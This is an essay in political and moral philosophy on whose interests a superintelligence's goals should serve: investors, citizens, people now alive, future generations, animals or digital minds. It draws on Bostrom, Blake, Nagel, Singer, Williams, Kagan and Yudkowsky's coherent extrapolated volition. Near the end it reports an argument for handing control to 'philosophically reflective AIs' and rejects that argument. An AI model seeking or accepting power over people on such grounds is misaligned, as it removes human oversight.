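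If an AI founder is free to leave her fortune to her children or to a hospital in Cleveland, perhaps she is also free to build an AI that serves only the people she chooses. But this freedom covers only what she owns. A board that gives away a company's money has less freedom, since it is spending other people's wealth for purposes in the company's charter. The founder's freedom also doesn't support any particular boundary, because it allows her to choose her family, her country or all of humanity without giving her a reason to prefer one over another.

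Most countries limit gifts, too. They tax large estates or the people who inherit them, or reserve part of an estate for the children, and they forbid people to buy votes for their friends. Giving someone control over a superintelligence would be more like buying them an election than leaving them an ordinary possession.

### Reward for risk, and the people who bear it

Investors can say that they risked money on companies that might have failed, and few people would do this if they couldn't keep large gains when a company succeeded. One of the LessWrong commenters turned down an invitation to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion, and was writing when the company planned to raise money at a value of $170 billion. Leaving aside delay and the dilution of early stakes, a bet that pays 170 times the investment breaks even if it has a 1 in 170 chance of succeeding. Early investors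 may well have thought their chances were better than that. If so, they would have invested for a smaller reward, and a government could tax part of the gain without making similar bets unattractive, provided investors trusted it not to take more.

The commenter had declined because of a different risk. They thought founders and early investors had made human extinction more likely, and found it hard to accept rewarding them with a windfall. An investor in an AI company can lose only what she put in, but people who never invested could lose their lives if the technology gets out of control. Anyone who thinks that risk earns a reward has to explain why only the investor's risk counts.

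Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that everybody should share the gains from superintelligence because everybody shares the risk. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, give the example of a little girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI. She would be exposed to the risk whether or not she agreed to it, so they argue that fairness requires that she get some "commensurate" part of the benefits if things go well. They generalise this into a *Risk Compensation Principle*, under which policymakers should consider compensating people for the risks that others impose on them, especially when no one could compensate them after the harm, for example because they would be dead.

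They give no formula for her share, but a simple one shows what it depends on. Let *p* be the probability of catastrophe, *L* her loss if it happens and *b* her benefit if it doesn't. On average, she comes out no worse off only if

*b* ≥ *pL* / (1 − *p*)

With a 1% risk, her benefit must be at least 1/99 of what she stands to lose (*L*), and with a 10% risk, at least 1/9. Since she stands to lose her life, even a small risk gives her a large claim. But the size of that claim depends on how officials measure *L*. If they use the amount of money a person would accept to run the risk, a poor girl will get less than a New York banker for the same danger. If they use what she would lose from her life, her claim is at least as strong as the banker's.

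The argument applies far beyond any country's borders. Bostrom and colleagues say the people exposed include, at a minimum, all humans alive when the dangerous transition happens. The argument doesn't require that they receive equal shares or cash. A defender of the owners could say that cheap medicines designed by AI would compensate the girl better than a dividend. That may be true, but then the company has to make sure the medicines reach her village.

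One harder problem is that many useful inventions expose strangers to some risk, and inventors would invent too little if they had to pay for every danger they created without being paid for the wider benefits. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge this in a note to their principle. The second problem is that compensation may be the wrong remedy. Another LessWrong commenter wrote that most of humanity does not want superintelligence and does "not consent to the risks". If that is the complaint, a share of the gains does not answer it.

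Bostrom and colleagues also offer an argument from self-interest, using Rawls's idea of choosing without knowing one's own position. When they wrote, nobody could be sure where advanced AI would be built or by whom. For most people a second million dollars is worth much less than the first, so it made sense for nearly everyone to agree in advance to share the gains, much as homeowners buy insurance before they know whose house will burn down. They apply the same reasoning to power, since most people would rather control their own life for certain than have a 10% chance of controlling ten lives and a 90% chance of controlling none.

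This argument has become weaker because, by 2026, the leading companies are well known and their shareholders have much less reason to insure against losing. *Superintelligence 28*, a summary of the book's discussion of collaboration, says that Bostrom wanted early agreement for this reason. It also notes that extra money may one day matter more to people who are already rich, for instance if it buys additional years of life. Someone who already expects to win would then have little selfish reason to share. The girl's claim doesn't weaken as the likely winners become known, because it rests on her exposure to danger.

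### Extrapolating only some people's values

Some people would base a superintelligence's goals on the values of a small group without wanting to limit the benefits to that group. For example, a LessWrong post proposed starting coherent extrapolated volition from Nobel Prize winners, on the grounds that the result might be better for the average person than starting from everybody.

His reasons were mostly practical. To include everyone, engineers might have to record billions of brains in extreme detail before they could switch the system on, and some people would refuse. A small group of similar people would disagree less, so the AI could get clearer instructions from them. He also trusted scientists more than humanity at large to be kind after reflection. He thought the unfairness of leaving people out was tiny compared with the joy and suffering at stake.

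If he is right, the prizewinners are only a means, and the aim is to benefit everyone. But everyone else would be gambling on the prizewinners just as they would on Moret's chief executive, though the prizewinners are a more distinguished group.

The main objection to the proposal uses a veil of ignorance. Yudkowsky asked AI designers to behave as they would want programmers from al-Qaeda to behave if al-Qaeda were building the AI. Nearly everyone would want those programmers to include all of humanity, not just the people the programmers admired. A designer who follows the same rule must include everyone too.

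The post's author replied that no such veil exists. He would want al-Qaeda to use all of humanity, but he was content to judge that its chosen group would be bad and Nobel Prize winners good. But al-Qaeda's programmers would be just as confident in their own judgment. A commenter compared choosing one's favourite group to defecting in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. That comparison matters most if several projects are racing and their designers reason alike. Another commenter pointed out that a designer really is ignorant in one respect, since he doesn't know all the flaws in his own morality.

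The practical reasons for scanning only a subset of people don't favour prizewinners. As one commenter noted, engineers could pick the subset by lottery. A random sample of a few thousand people would also avoid nearly all the scanning, and it would give everyone alive the same chance of being included. The author's remaining reason is faith in the character of scientists, but the Nobel committees for physics, chemistry and medicine don't select for character.

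### Living under the same state

Philosophers who defend a boundary around citizens usually accept that people everywhere matter equally. Michael Blake (2001) opens *Distributive justice, state coercion, and autonomy* by admitting that state borders seem to put "an arbitrary limit" on liberal guarantees, then argues that the same respect for every person can require different things inside and outside a state.

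He starts from the idea that people should be able to run their own lives. Coercion interferes with this, so whoever coerces people owes them a justification that they could reasonably accept. A state constantly coerces its people, both by jailing criminals and by enforcing the laws on property, contracts and taxes that help determine who ends up rich. It must therefore justify those laws to the people who do worst under them, and it will struggle to do so if the gap between rich and poor is very large. A person abroad is entitled to enough for an independent life, but because she doesn't live under those laws, she isn't owed a justification of why she has less than an American.

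Nagel (2005), in *The Problem of Global Justice*, adds that citizens are also supposed to have made their laws themselves, because the state acts in their name. He thinks this makes inequality among them a matter of justice. In a passage that the Mises Review quotes, he says that in Rawls's theory the objection to arbitrary inequality "gets a foothold only because of the societal context". If Nagel is right, the arbitrariness of birthplace is not an objection to a national AI fund. People who don't share a state may have unequal prospects for arbitrary reasons without anyone treating them unjustly. But they would still have a claim to relief from extreme suffering and to protection of their basic rights.

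These arguments fit residents better than OpenAI's "every citizen". The nurse in Houston pays American taxes and can go to an American prison, so on Blake's view she has as good a claim as her neighbours. So does the farm worker without legal status, who feels the force of the law more than most. The retiree in Lisbon must still file an American tax return, but Portuguese law governs most of her daily life.

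Nagel's condition seems closer to citizenship, since the nurse can't vote. But it would be perverse for a state to deny her a vote and then use that to justify denying her a dividend. A defender of Nagel would do better to say that the state claims to act for all its permanent residents, in which case the boundary includes her again.

AI companies create a further problem because several states enforce the laws that make them profitable. When a company sells subscriptions in Kenya, Kenyan courts protect its contracts and copyrights. On Blake's reasoning, Kenya must justify those laws to Kenyans, and it could do so partly by taxing the sales and spending the money at home. Each country would then have its own beneficiaries and some of the proceeds. This is very different from one country taking half of a company's stock and distributing profits earned worldwide.

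American officials also coerce people at the border, where they stop most Kenyan programmers from moving to Austin, by force if necessary. Defenders of Blake can say that keeping someone out is less intrusive than governing her whole life, and so needs a different justification. But they still have to provide one, and the fact that she lives outside American laws is a poor justification when those laws keep her out. *On the surprising implications of coercion theory* argues that the theory, applied consistently, makes considerable demands beyond borders. It also questions whether coercion at home requires equal shares. If people need a state in order to be free, its coercion is already justified without equal shares. If its coercion is not justified, money won't repair the wrong, though equal political power might. On that view, Blake's argument supports giving people a political say but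 not a dividend.

Simon Caney rejects the restriction altogether. In *Coercion, Justification, and Inequality* (2015), he says it is unjust for some people to have vastly better opportunities than others, whether or not they share a state. In *The Boundary of Justice and the Justice of Boundaries*, Tan describes a common strategy for defending that conclusion, which is to show that each accepted reason for equality within a state also applies globally.

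Even if Blake and Nagel are right about equality, they don't show that the wealth from AI is the nation's to divide. A family has special reasons to share its dinner fairly among its members, but those reasons don't entitle it to food that belongs to the neighbours. Kenyan data workers and programmers can likewise argue that some of the wealth from AI belongs to them.

### National responsibility, inheritance and global cooperation

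David Miller's theory does bear on who the wealth belongs to. In *National Responsibility and Global Justice* (2007), he argues that nations make collective choices and should, within limits, live with the results. Suppose two societies begin with equal resources, and one saves and plans ahead while the other spends everything. If outsiders later equalise their wealth, they make the first society's saving and planning pointless. An American could say that the United States chose to fund research universities and keep its markets open, and that AI is part of the reward.

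The same could be said of several countries. Canadian public money supported Geoffrey Hinton's research on neural networks in Toronto when few others were interested. DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, began in London, with founders who had studied at British universities. If a nation's good decisions give it a claim, Canada and Britain have claims on American companies. Miller also thinks that nations are responsible for the harm they do to others. A country that takes the gains from AI because it made AI possible should therefore expect the girl in Azerbaijan to seek compensation for any harm AI does to her.

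Joseph Carens's comparison between citizenship and feudal privilege applies to all these defenders of the nation. A duke might have divided his income fairly among the people of his estate because they all lived under his authority. That would not have explained why his estate should be so much richer than the next one, or why a peasant born across the river should have to stay there. Similarly, Blake and Nagel can justify equality among citizens, but their arguments don't justify inequality between countries or restrictions on moving between them.

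Carens also argued that a strict belief in property rights does not support national boundaries. If a farmer wants to hire a foreigner, the farmer's freedom to do so is a reason against a border that prevents it. Someone who invokes property rights to defend AI companies against Sanders's fund should be equally suspicious of a rule that the companies' gains belong to Americans.

In *The Birthright Lottery* (2009), Ayelet Shachar replaces the feudal comparison with a legal one, treating citizenship in a rich country as a kind of inherited property, like an estate that stays in one family for ever. She would keep inherited citizenship but have those who benefit from it pay a levy to improve the lives of children born elsewhere. She would also let people gain citizenship through a genuine connection to a society, as the nurse in Houston has. An American AI fund could adopt both ideas by paying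 everyone with real ties to the country and setting aside part of its income for people abroad. They would then get a smaller amount instead of nothing, though this would not satisfy anyone who thinks the programmers in Austin and Nairobi should get the same.

In *Political Theory and International Relations* (1979), Charles Beitz argued that trade and investment had joined most of the world into one scheme of cooperation, so Rawls's principles should apply to the whole scheme. Inequalities would then have to benefit the worst-off people in the world, not just the worst-off Americans.

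AI fits Beitz's argument from cooperation well. A single chatbot answer may depend on a chip from Taiwan, text from a hundred countries, the judgments of Kenyan data workers and a data centre in Ireland. Nagel would reply that cooperating in this way doesn't make people joint authors of a system of law. Even if Beitz is right, an argument based on cooperation also excludes people. A herder in South Sudan who has no phone and sells nothing abroad takes no part in producing AI, yet he is usually the first person believers in global justice want to help. Beitz later stopped relying on cooperation and appealed instead to moral capacities that all people share, including the herder.

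### What voters have been asked, and a British version

Press reports in July 2026 described overwhelming American support for taking a public stake in AI companies, based on Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026). Verasight surveyed 1,690 US adults from 18 June to 29 June, with a margin of error of 2.8 points. It randomly gave each person one of two questions about a law to transfer half of AI companies' stock to a public fund, only one of which named Sanders. Without his name, 69% supported the law, including 82% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans. With his name, support was 64% overall and 48% among Republicans. If the sample was split evenly, the margin of error for each version was about four points, so the five-point overall gap could be due to chance.

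Gizmodo's *Over 2/3 of Americans Support Bernie Sanders-Style AI Stock Ownership Plan* quotes the version of the question that named Sanders, which asked about a law to make AI companies "transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public". Verasight reports no question about people abroad, so respondents could choose between the present owners and the American public, but not between the American public and anyone else. The result is evidence that Americans reject limiting AI's benefits to its present owners, but it doesn't show that they would exclude Kenyans. A pollster could test this by offering half the sample a fund "owned by people everywhere", which might well get less support.

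Others in the American debate also define who should benefit by nationality. In 2021 Altman proposed an "American Equity Fund" to which large companies would contribute shares worth 2.5% of their market value every year. According to Diamant's *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry's economic benefits grows* (2026), the fund would have paid every adult American in cash and stock. It would therefore have excluded American children as well as non-Americans. CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026) describes a survey that tested 79 economic policies, including a national wealth fund and payments for people's data. CSAIP says it wants the gains from AI to reach "all Americans".

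British politicians have drawn the same kind of boundary around the UK. In *A Piece of the Machine*, the Labour MP Liam Byrne (2026) proposes a National AI Dividend Fund, which would take a share of the profits when British public money, infrastructure, data or other scarce assets help to create private wealth. He would build it by expanding the Sovereign AI Fund, which Kendall launched as technology secretary in April (*Tech Secretary launches Sovereign AI*, 2026).

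Byrne has two reasons, and they favour different people. One is contribution. Data centres need land, planning permission and above all electricity, and he reports that firms such as Microsoft have been offered grid connections as late as 2033. If Britain speeds up these connections, it has earned something. That gives Britain a reason to charge for what it supplies, and Kenya or Ireland could charge for the same reason.

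His other reason is public consent. He cites a poll by King's College London in which 65% of the British public expected the economic benefits of AI to go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies, and only 7% expected them to be shared fairly across society. Byrne fears an American-style revolt against data centres, and wants to give voters an answer to "What's in it for me?" This may be politically shrewd, but it favours people who can block a planning application or refuse to use AI at work over people like the girl in Azerbaijan, who can do neither.

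LabourList (2026) argues for a British fund by comparing data to North Sea oil. Norway put its oil revenues into a fund now worth more than £1.5 trillion, but Britain did not, and the article warns against losing "the wealth each of us helps create" to a few technology companies. Beitz argued that people choosing principles without knowing their country would not let each country keep whatever resources happened to lie under its soil, which would challenge a national claim even to oil. A national claim to data is harder still to defend, because the oil was all in one place, whereas the models learned from British writing mixed with everyone else's, and "each of us" describes a Kenyan contributor as well as a British one.

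## People now alive and humans: time and species as limits

A boundary around everyone now alive includes the programmer in Nairobi, the herder in South Sudan and the girl in Azerbaijan, so it avoids most objections about birthplace, but it excludes everyone who will be born later. A boundary around all humans, present and future, includes those people but excludes animals and any digital minds that turn out to have interests. People don't choose their century or species any more than they choose their country, so anyone who defends these boundaries needs some other reason to think time or species matters.

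### Whether something can be bad if it is bad for nobody

The main philosophical reason for favouring existing people is the *person-affecting view*, which holds that one outcome is worse than another only if it is worse for someone. Derek Parfit, a leading critic of the view, expressed it as "what is bad must be bad for someone". Jan Narveson wrote that people should favour "making people happy" but be "neutral" about "making happy people". A couple who decide against having a third child do not wrong that child, because the child never exists.

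The view that a choice is wrong only if it is bad for someone does not justify leaving everyone born after today out of an AI's beneficiary set. In the careful version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*, the choice must be bad for at least one person "who does or will exist", which includes future people. Suppose a mechanic fits faulty brakes to a school bus in 2026, and in 2036 they fail and injure a six-year-old girl. She had not been conceived when he did the work, but he has left her worse off than she would have been. On this view, her injury counts against his choice.

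The problem arises from choices that affect which people are born. If a couple conceive a month later, a different egg and sperm meet, and a different child is born. Large changes to a society affect when people meet and have children, so after a few generations the whole population consists of different people than it otherwise would have. Parfit asked how many people could truly claim that they would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and cars. AI that changed where people work and how long they live would probably have the same effect. Most people alive in 2200 would then owe their existence to how earlier people developed AI and shared its benefits.

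This creates the *non-identity problem*. In Parfit's best-known example, a community uses up its natural resources, which makes life slightly better for two centuries and much worse afterwards. An AI fund for people now alive could have a similar result if its managers spent everything. The people of 2300 would have hard lives that were still worth living, but if the managers had saved more, other people would have been born instead. So the spending leaves nobody worse off than they would otherwise have been, and under the person-affecting view it isn't wrong.

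Parfit thought this was a fault in the view, because such a fall in the quality of life must give people some reason to conserve. Many philosophers agree, and judge outcomes impersonally, by how well people's lives go, whoever those people are. The simplest impersonal theory adds up everyone's well-being, which leads to what Parfit called the *repugnant conclusion*. Ten billion people whose lives are worth 80 units each have 800 billion units in total. A trillion people whose lives are barely worth living, at 1 unit each, have a trillion units, so the theory ranks that outcome higher. Some philosophers try to avoid both problems by giving weight to both personal and impersonal values. Others argue that a choice can wrong someone even if she would not have existed without it. A few accept that depletion is not wrong.

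Designers can decide whether a girl born in 2060 should count without settling this dispute. Narveson's neutrality is about whether to create her. Once she exists, she is one of the people he was in favour of making happy. Suppose engineers build an AI in 2027 to serve only the people alive then, and in 2065 it refuses her a medicine. The non-identity problem may excuse the engineers, since she would probably never have been born if they had chosen a different boundary. But it doesn't excuse the refusal, which leaves her sicker than she would otherwise have been. An AI that runs for decades would make choices like this every day, and they are wrong even on the person-affecting view.

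### A date that keeps moving

The group "everyone now alive" also changes every day. In 2025, 132 million babies were born and 63 million people died, according to *How many people die and how many are born each year?* (Ritchie and Mathieu, 2023), which Our World in Data keeps up to date. About 360,000 babies were born each day, or 250 a minute. If designers closed the list of beneficiaries at midnight on New Year's Eve, they would exclude a girl born in Nairobi ten minutes later and about 2,500 other babies born in those ten minutes.

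She objects to more than where the cut-off falls, because it is hard to see why being alive on the chosen date should matter at all. She has to be alive when the AI hands out a medicine to benefit from it, but whether she was alive when engineers wrote the AI's goals has nothing to do with whether the medicine will work on her or how much she needs it.

The number of people with this complaint would grow quickly. Ritchie and Mathieu report projections of around 135 million births a year for the next two decades, or 2.7 billion in all. If the set of beneficiaries closed today, more than a quarter of the people alive in the late 2040s would be outside it. The set would also shrink as its members died, and if a fund paid them a fixed total every year, each survivor's share would grow.

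One argument for a cut-off date has some force. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn argued that people exposed to the dangers of superintelligence should be compensated, and someone born after the danger has passed was never exposed to it. That would support a cut-off at the end of the dangerous period, but not on the day the designers finish their work, because a baby born the next day would face nearly all the danger. The argument would also justify only an extra payment to those who faced the risk, like a veteran's pension, and not the exclusion of people born later from AI's other benefits.

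The obvious fix is to let the set grow, so that *D* always contains everyone alive at the time. The girl in Nairobi joins it when she is born. Moret's proposal for sentient beings works this way. But nothing protects people before they join, and an AI that served only the set's current members might leave little for people born in 2100.

Moret points out a danger in counting future people in advance. An AI that aims to satisfy everyone who will exist after it acts could create an enormous number of digital minds with very simple wishes and satisfy them all, and these minds would outweigh everybody else. Moret would therefore let the wishes of those who already exist determine which new beings the AI creates. A government could address the more ordinary worry about people in 2100 by saving part of the money, as Norway does with its oil revenue, without first working out who will be born.

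### Bostrom's calculation for existing people

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, shows how much leaving out future people can affect a conclusion. He asks when people should launch a superintelligence that might kill everyone but might also cure ageing, and judges the answer by the interests of people who already exist. He calls this a person-affecting perspective, though it is narrower than the encyclopedia's version, which also covers people who will exist.

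His simplest model compares launching now with never launching. He takes the average person to have 40 years left. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, life expectancy would be around 1,400 years. With a probability *x* that the launch kills everybody, launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. The answer depends heavily on the cure for ageing. If a successful launch added only 20 years, so that people could expect 60 instead of 40, the highest acceptable risk would be one in three.

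People could also wait while researchers made the technology safer. In Bostrom's basic model of waiting, the average person's expected years of life if the launch happens after *t* years are

*E*(*t*) = 40 × (1 − e^(−*t*/40)) + e^(−*t*/40) × (1 − *P*(*t*)) × 1,400

The first term is the time she can expect to live before the launch. The second is her chance of surviving until the launch, times the chance that the launch goes well, times the years she would then gain. *P*(*t*) is the risk of catastrophe, which falls as safety research advances.

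Suppose the risk is 20% today and would be 5% in 50 years. A launch today gives the average person 0.8 × 1,400, or 1,120 expected years. If everyone waits, she has only a 29% chance of living to see the launch, and her expected years fall to about 410. Waiting is therefore much worse for existing people. But it also raises humanity's chance of surviving the launch from 80% to 95%. The formula gives this increase no weight, though someone who cares whether there are any people in 2150 may value it highly.

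Bostrom adds many refinements, such as discounting distant years and giving extra weight to the worst-off. In most of his scenarios, the best delay is short. His practical conclusion is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that people should move quickly towards the capability and perhaps pause briefly before deploying it fully.

He does not present this as the whole of ethics. He leaves the impersonal perspective for future work, sets aside digital minds with moral status as one of several "arcane" matters he considers important, and excludes the question of which countries or developers would gain most. He also writes that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". He is less guarded in his conclusion, where he says the right comparison for developing superintelligence is surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. Unlike a patient who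 chooses a risky operation, people who launch a superintelligence risk the existence of everyone who might have come after them as well as their own lives.

The simple model implies that villagers in 1400 should have used a machine with a 10% chance of curing ageing and a 90% chance of killing all of humanity, had one existed. If they had 30 years left on average, the machine would have raised their expected years to 140. Nobody alive today would have been among the people whose benefit they counted. If the person-affecting view is right, the villagers would have done nothing bad to us by preventing our births, but few people would say they had considered everything that mattered.

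A cure for ageing would also make the effects of a cut-off date last much longer. With ordinary lifespans, everyone on a closed list of beneficiaries would be dead in little more than a century. If they could expect to live for 1,400 years, they would become a lasting upper class, and the girl born ten minutes too late would live beside them for centuries.

### Singer's charge of speciesism

A boundary around all humans, including those not yet born, avoids this problem but is still open to the charge of *speciesism*, Richard Ryder's word, which Singer popularised in *Animal Liberation* (1975). *Science and Speciesism* recounts that Singer defined it as a "prejudice or attitude of bias" in favour of one's own species, and that he drew on Henry Sidgwick's claim that no individual's good matters more than another's from the point of view "of the Universe". Singer thinks a being is entitled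 to consideration because it has interests, so in his view ignoring a pig's suffering because it is a pig resembles ignoring a person's suffering because of her race.

Most people answer that humans have abilities pigs lack, such as language, reasoning and planning for the distant future. The philosopher Cora Diamond's *Eating Meat and Eating People* (1978) sets out Singer's reply before criticising it. Singer points out that some humans lack these abilities too. A newborn baby can't speak or plan, and some people with profound cognitive disabilities never will. If the lack of language justified experiments on pigs, it would also justify experiments on these people. Nearly everyone finds that monstrous, so it seems that language was not their real reason for protecting humans. That leaves species, and Singer asks why species should matter any more than race.

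This argument, often called the argument from marginal cases, is very effective against a boundary that people defend by citing abilities. No test of ability includes all humans and only humans. A rule that admitted only beings who can reason would exclude some humans, while a rule that admitted all beings with the abilities of the least able humans would include many animals.

Diamond was a vegetarian, but she thought Singer had misunderstood why people treat each other as they do. She observed that people don't eat someone who has died in a car crash, even though a corpse has no abilities and can't suffer. They regard a human being as something one does not eat, and they don't base that attitude on what humans can do. If she is right, the argument from marginal cases refutes a justification that most people never relied on. That leaves open whether their attitude is a good one.

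### What membership can justify

In a late lecture, "The Human Prejudice", Bernard Williams argued that "because it's a human being" can be a reason by itself, without any appeal to what humans can do. In his own summary, which appears in the University of Oregon's *The Human Prejudice*, he said that philosophers who call this a prejudice like racism are trying to "project human attitudes onto the universe", and that they suppose anyone who favours humans must believe humans are more important in the scheme of things. Williams replied that the universe has no point of view from which humans could matter more than pigs or the same as them. He thought the fact that humans matter more to humans was enough reason to favour them.

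Williams tested this with a story about wise, fair and benevolent aliens who conclude, after careful study, that the planet would be better off without people. He thought a human could resist them without having to find a mistake in their reasoning, and that the sensible question to ask a human who sided with the aliens was which side she was on.

Williams thought favouring humans differs from racism because "because he's white" rarely works as a reason even for racists. They usually add false claims about intelligence or character, while "because she's human" needs no such support. In *A Sensible Speciesism?*, Grau (2016) defends Williams and reports the philosopher Julian Savulescu's reply that Williams underestimated how much racism and favouring humans have in common and ignored the arbitrariness of species membership. Savulescu seems right that the difference is less secure than Williams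 thought. A racist could drop the false claims and just say that he sides with his own. Most people would still condemn him, so loyalty to a group can't be enough to justify favouring it.

Williams's case has another gap. The teaching notes *Bernard Williams, The "Human Prejudice" ("privilege")* point out that a critic of human privilege doesn't need the universe's point of view either. A human can look at a pig in a crate and judge, as a human, that its pain matters as much as her own.

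Even if Williams is right, his argument only lets humans give extra weight to humans. The human boundary requires much more, because it gives animals no weight of their own. A mother may save her own child from a fire before her neighbour's, but she may not burn the neighbour's furniture while the neighbour's child is in the house to keep her own child warm. The boundary treats animals more like the neighbour's child in the second case. Williams himself thought people should care about animal suffering.

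Shelly Kagan once found Singer's charge that speciesism is a mere prejudice compelling, but in *What's wrong with speciesism?* (2016) he argues that Singer has not shown this. Singer has to rely at some point on the judgement that suffering matters, and someone who thinks human suffering matters more is relying on a judgement too. Kagan also argues that hardly anyone is a speciesist. *The Moral Significance of Animal Suffering*, an Oxford blog post about his lecture on the subject, gives his example of Superman, who comes from another planet and belongs to another species. Nobody thinks Superman's interests count for less. Kagan suggests that people care instead about whether someone is a *person*, a being who is aware of herself and has plans and preferences about her future.

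To account for humans who lack those capacities, Kagan proposes *modal personism*, the view that a being also has a higher status if it could have been a person. A man whose brain was damaged at birth could have grown up to make plans, whereas a pig never could. Kagan says the view deserves consideration, but he isn't confident that it can be defended.

McMahan, in *On 'Modal Personism'* (2015), doubts that modal personism covers the cases it needs to. A person can survive an injury that destroys most of her abilities. But some humans never had the genes to grow a brain that could support a person's mental life, and McMahan doubts that any person could have existed with such a body. If so, these humans could not have been persons, and modal personism gives them the same status as Singer's argument did. One could instead base their status on their belonging to a species whose typical adults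 are persons. Singer, replying to Kagan in *Why Speciesism is Wrong* (2016), notes that defenders of natural law ethics have long held that view and that critics have long attacked it. It is odd to judge an individual by what is typical of others, just as it would be odd for a university to admit a student who can't do algebra on the grounds that most of her family can.

Even if modal personism succeeds, it does not support a boundary around humans, because that boundary would exclude Superman and a digital mind that was aware of itself and made plans. Pigs would have a lower status than people, but Kagan does not claim that their interests count for nothing. So Williams and Kagan offer reasons to rank humans, or persons, ahead of pigs, but not to leave pigs out.

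### Letting humans speak for animals

Someone can accept that animals matter and still think an AI needs no instruction to care about them. If the AI does what humans would want on reflection, and humans ought to protect animals, it will protect animals. Yudkowsky's proposal relies on this indirect inclusion, which Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* explains in detail.

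According to Arbital, designers who wrote animals into the AI's goals might be making a mistake that nobody could later correct. Leaving the question to people's extrapolated wishes avoids this risk. If nearly everyone would conclude after long thought that mammals matter, the AI will act on that conclusion. If they would not, including mammals "wasn't right", and the designers had no good reason to do it.

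Arbital also warns that nobody knows what an animal would want if it knew more and thought longer. Animals extrapolated in this way might outvote the humans and choose to become "God-Emperors" who rule over other, suffering animals.

Finally, a small group that cared a great deal about animals could protect them. Arbital describes a bargaining model in which each person can spend a limited amount of influence on the issues that matter most to her. Few people would gain much from hurting animals once a superintelligence had made everyone rich, so a committed minority of vegans could probably prevent it.

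Moret objects that a humans-only CEV would protect animals only as far as humans cared about them. Reflection might turn people against factory farming, but if it didn't, the animals would go on suffering. The objection also applies to wild animals that a civilisation spreading through space might take to other planets, and to digital creatures that might suffer in its detailed simulations. The number of victims could be far greater than on Earth today.

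Arbital's claim that a choice "wasn't right" if extrapolated humans would reject it is the weakest part of its case. In the theory of ethics the page relies on, what "right" refers to when a person uses the word depends on what that person would want after reflection. A vegan's judgement therefore depends on her own extrapolated wishes, which may differ from the majority's. Arbital admits that such differences are possible when it discusses the "selfish bastards" problem, in which 90% of people would, even after reflection, happily own artificial people as slaves. Its remedy is to let the extrapolated wishes of the people who built the AI veto the outcome. The AI would then start again without the parts of people's wishes that show no concern for others. This would improve the odds for artificial people, but they would still depend on the builders' concern for them.

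The bargaining model is also less reassuring than it looks, because it rewards strong feelings of every kind and may give power to a few devoted sadists as well as a few devoted vegans. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky accepted an objection from Thomas Cederborg to one version of the model, in which each person has an equal chance of becoming dictator if the negotiations fail. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. A 1% chance of hell then cancels out even a 99% chance of heaven, so the 1% could demand control of nearly all the resources in return for not creating hell.

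Arbital concedes that its first two arguments would also justify leaving out most humans. The people who built the AI could say that if they ought to care about everyone else, their own extrapolated wishes would reveal it, and that other people's wishes might contain something horrible. So Arbital relies on a further argument, that animals can't support or obstruct the project and that "people who are still alive" is an easy group to agree on. But it makes an exception for babies and for remote tribes who have never heard of AI, though they can't obstruct the project either. It includes them partly because ignoring them would be unkind and because they will live in the future the AI creates. The second reason also applies to pigs and to babies born the day after the designers finish.

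Moret has the stronger argument about whether indirect protection is enough. His solution is harder to accept, because he would have the AI extrapolate the wishes of every sentient being, and he admits that nobody knows what a squirrel's extrapolated wishes would be. Factory farms alone slaughter about ten times as many land animals each year as there are people, so animals could easily outvote humans. Moret thinks that the animals who might suffer would object so strongly that no terrible outcome could win. That is plausible for the worst outcomes, but less reassuring about merely strange ones, such as a world that suited squirrels well but people badly.

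Both sides treat standing, or having one's interests count, as inseparable from having a say in decisions. In Yudkowsky's proposal, the AI takes direct account of a being's interests only by consulting its extrapolated wishes, so pigs can have standing only if they get a vote. Designers could instead tell the AI to count the suffering of pigs directly, much as a court considers a baby's welfare without asking the baby's opinion, and leave other decisions to people. This would remove the worry about animal God-Emperors, because the pigs would have no vote.

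Someone would still have to decide how much pigs' suffering should count, and a mistake could be serious. Moret himself warns that an AI built to care about digital minds might create huge numbers of them and then fail to notice their suffering. He also fears that campaigning for animals could provoke a backlash that leaves them worse off. These are good reasons to be careful about how an AI includes animals, but they don't show that animals' interests should count only when humans happen to care about them.

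### Digital minds with very large interests

Nobody knows whether an AI could have interests. If it could, including it would raise a problem that including pigs doesn't, because people could copy it. In Hibbard's formula, each member of the beneficiary set *D* has the weight 1/|*D*|. If *D* contained 8.2 billion people and a company then ran a trillion copies of a digital mind, humans would hold less than 1% of the total weight. Anyone with enough computers could give most of the weight to a digital mind by running more copies of it.

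A digital mind might also gain far more than a human does from the same resources. Philosophers call such a being a *utility monster*, because maximising total happiness would mean giving it everything. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom call such minds "super-beneficiaries" and discuss a compromise in which they get 99.99% of resources and humans get 0.01%. If the economy grew more than 10,000 times larger, that 0.01% would be more than everything people have today.

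AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (September 2026) presents this compromise as a warning. The essay argues that many people who work on AI hold utilitarian views, on which only total well-being matters and species makes no difference. It cites researcher Andrew Critch's estimate that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior. The essay grants that perhaps none of the influential people it names would endorse extinction. But it argues that some utilitarians, if they had to choose, might think it worth risking human survival for a chance of vast numbers of blissful AIs. It also doubts that anyone could guarantee humans their 0.01%.

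Writers on the other side think that ignoring AI's interests could be a grave wrong. AI Frontiers quotes Singer as saying that a sentient AI would deserve at least the moral status of animals. It also cites the philosopher Matthew Adelstein, who has argued for handing control to "philosophically reflective AIs" because they are more likely than humans to get important moral questions right. Someone could easily accept Singer's proposal, which would give AIs moral standing, and still reject Adelstein's, which would give them power over everyone else.

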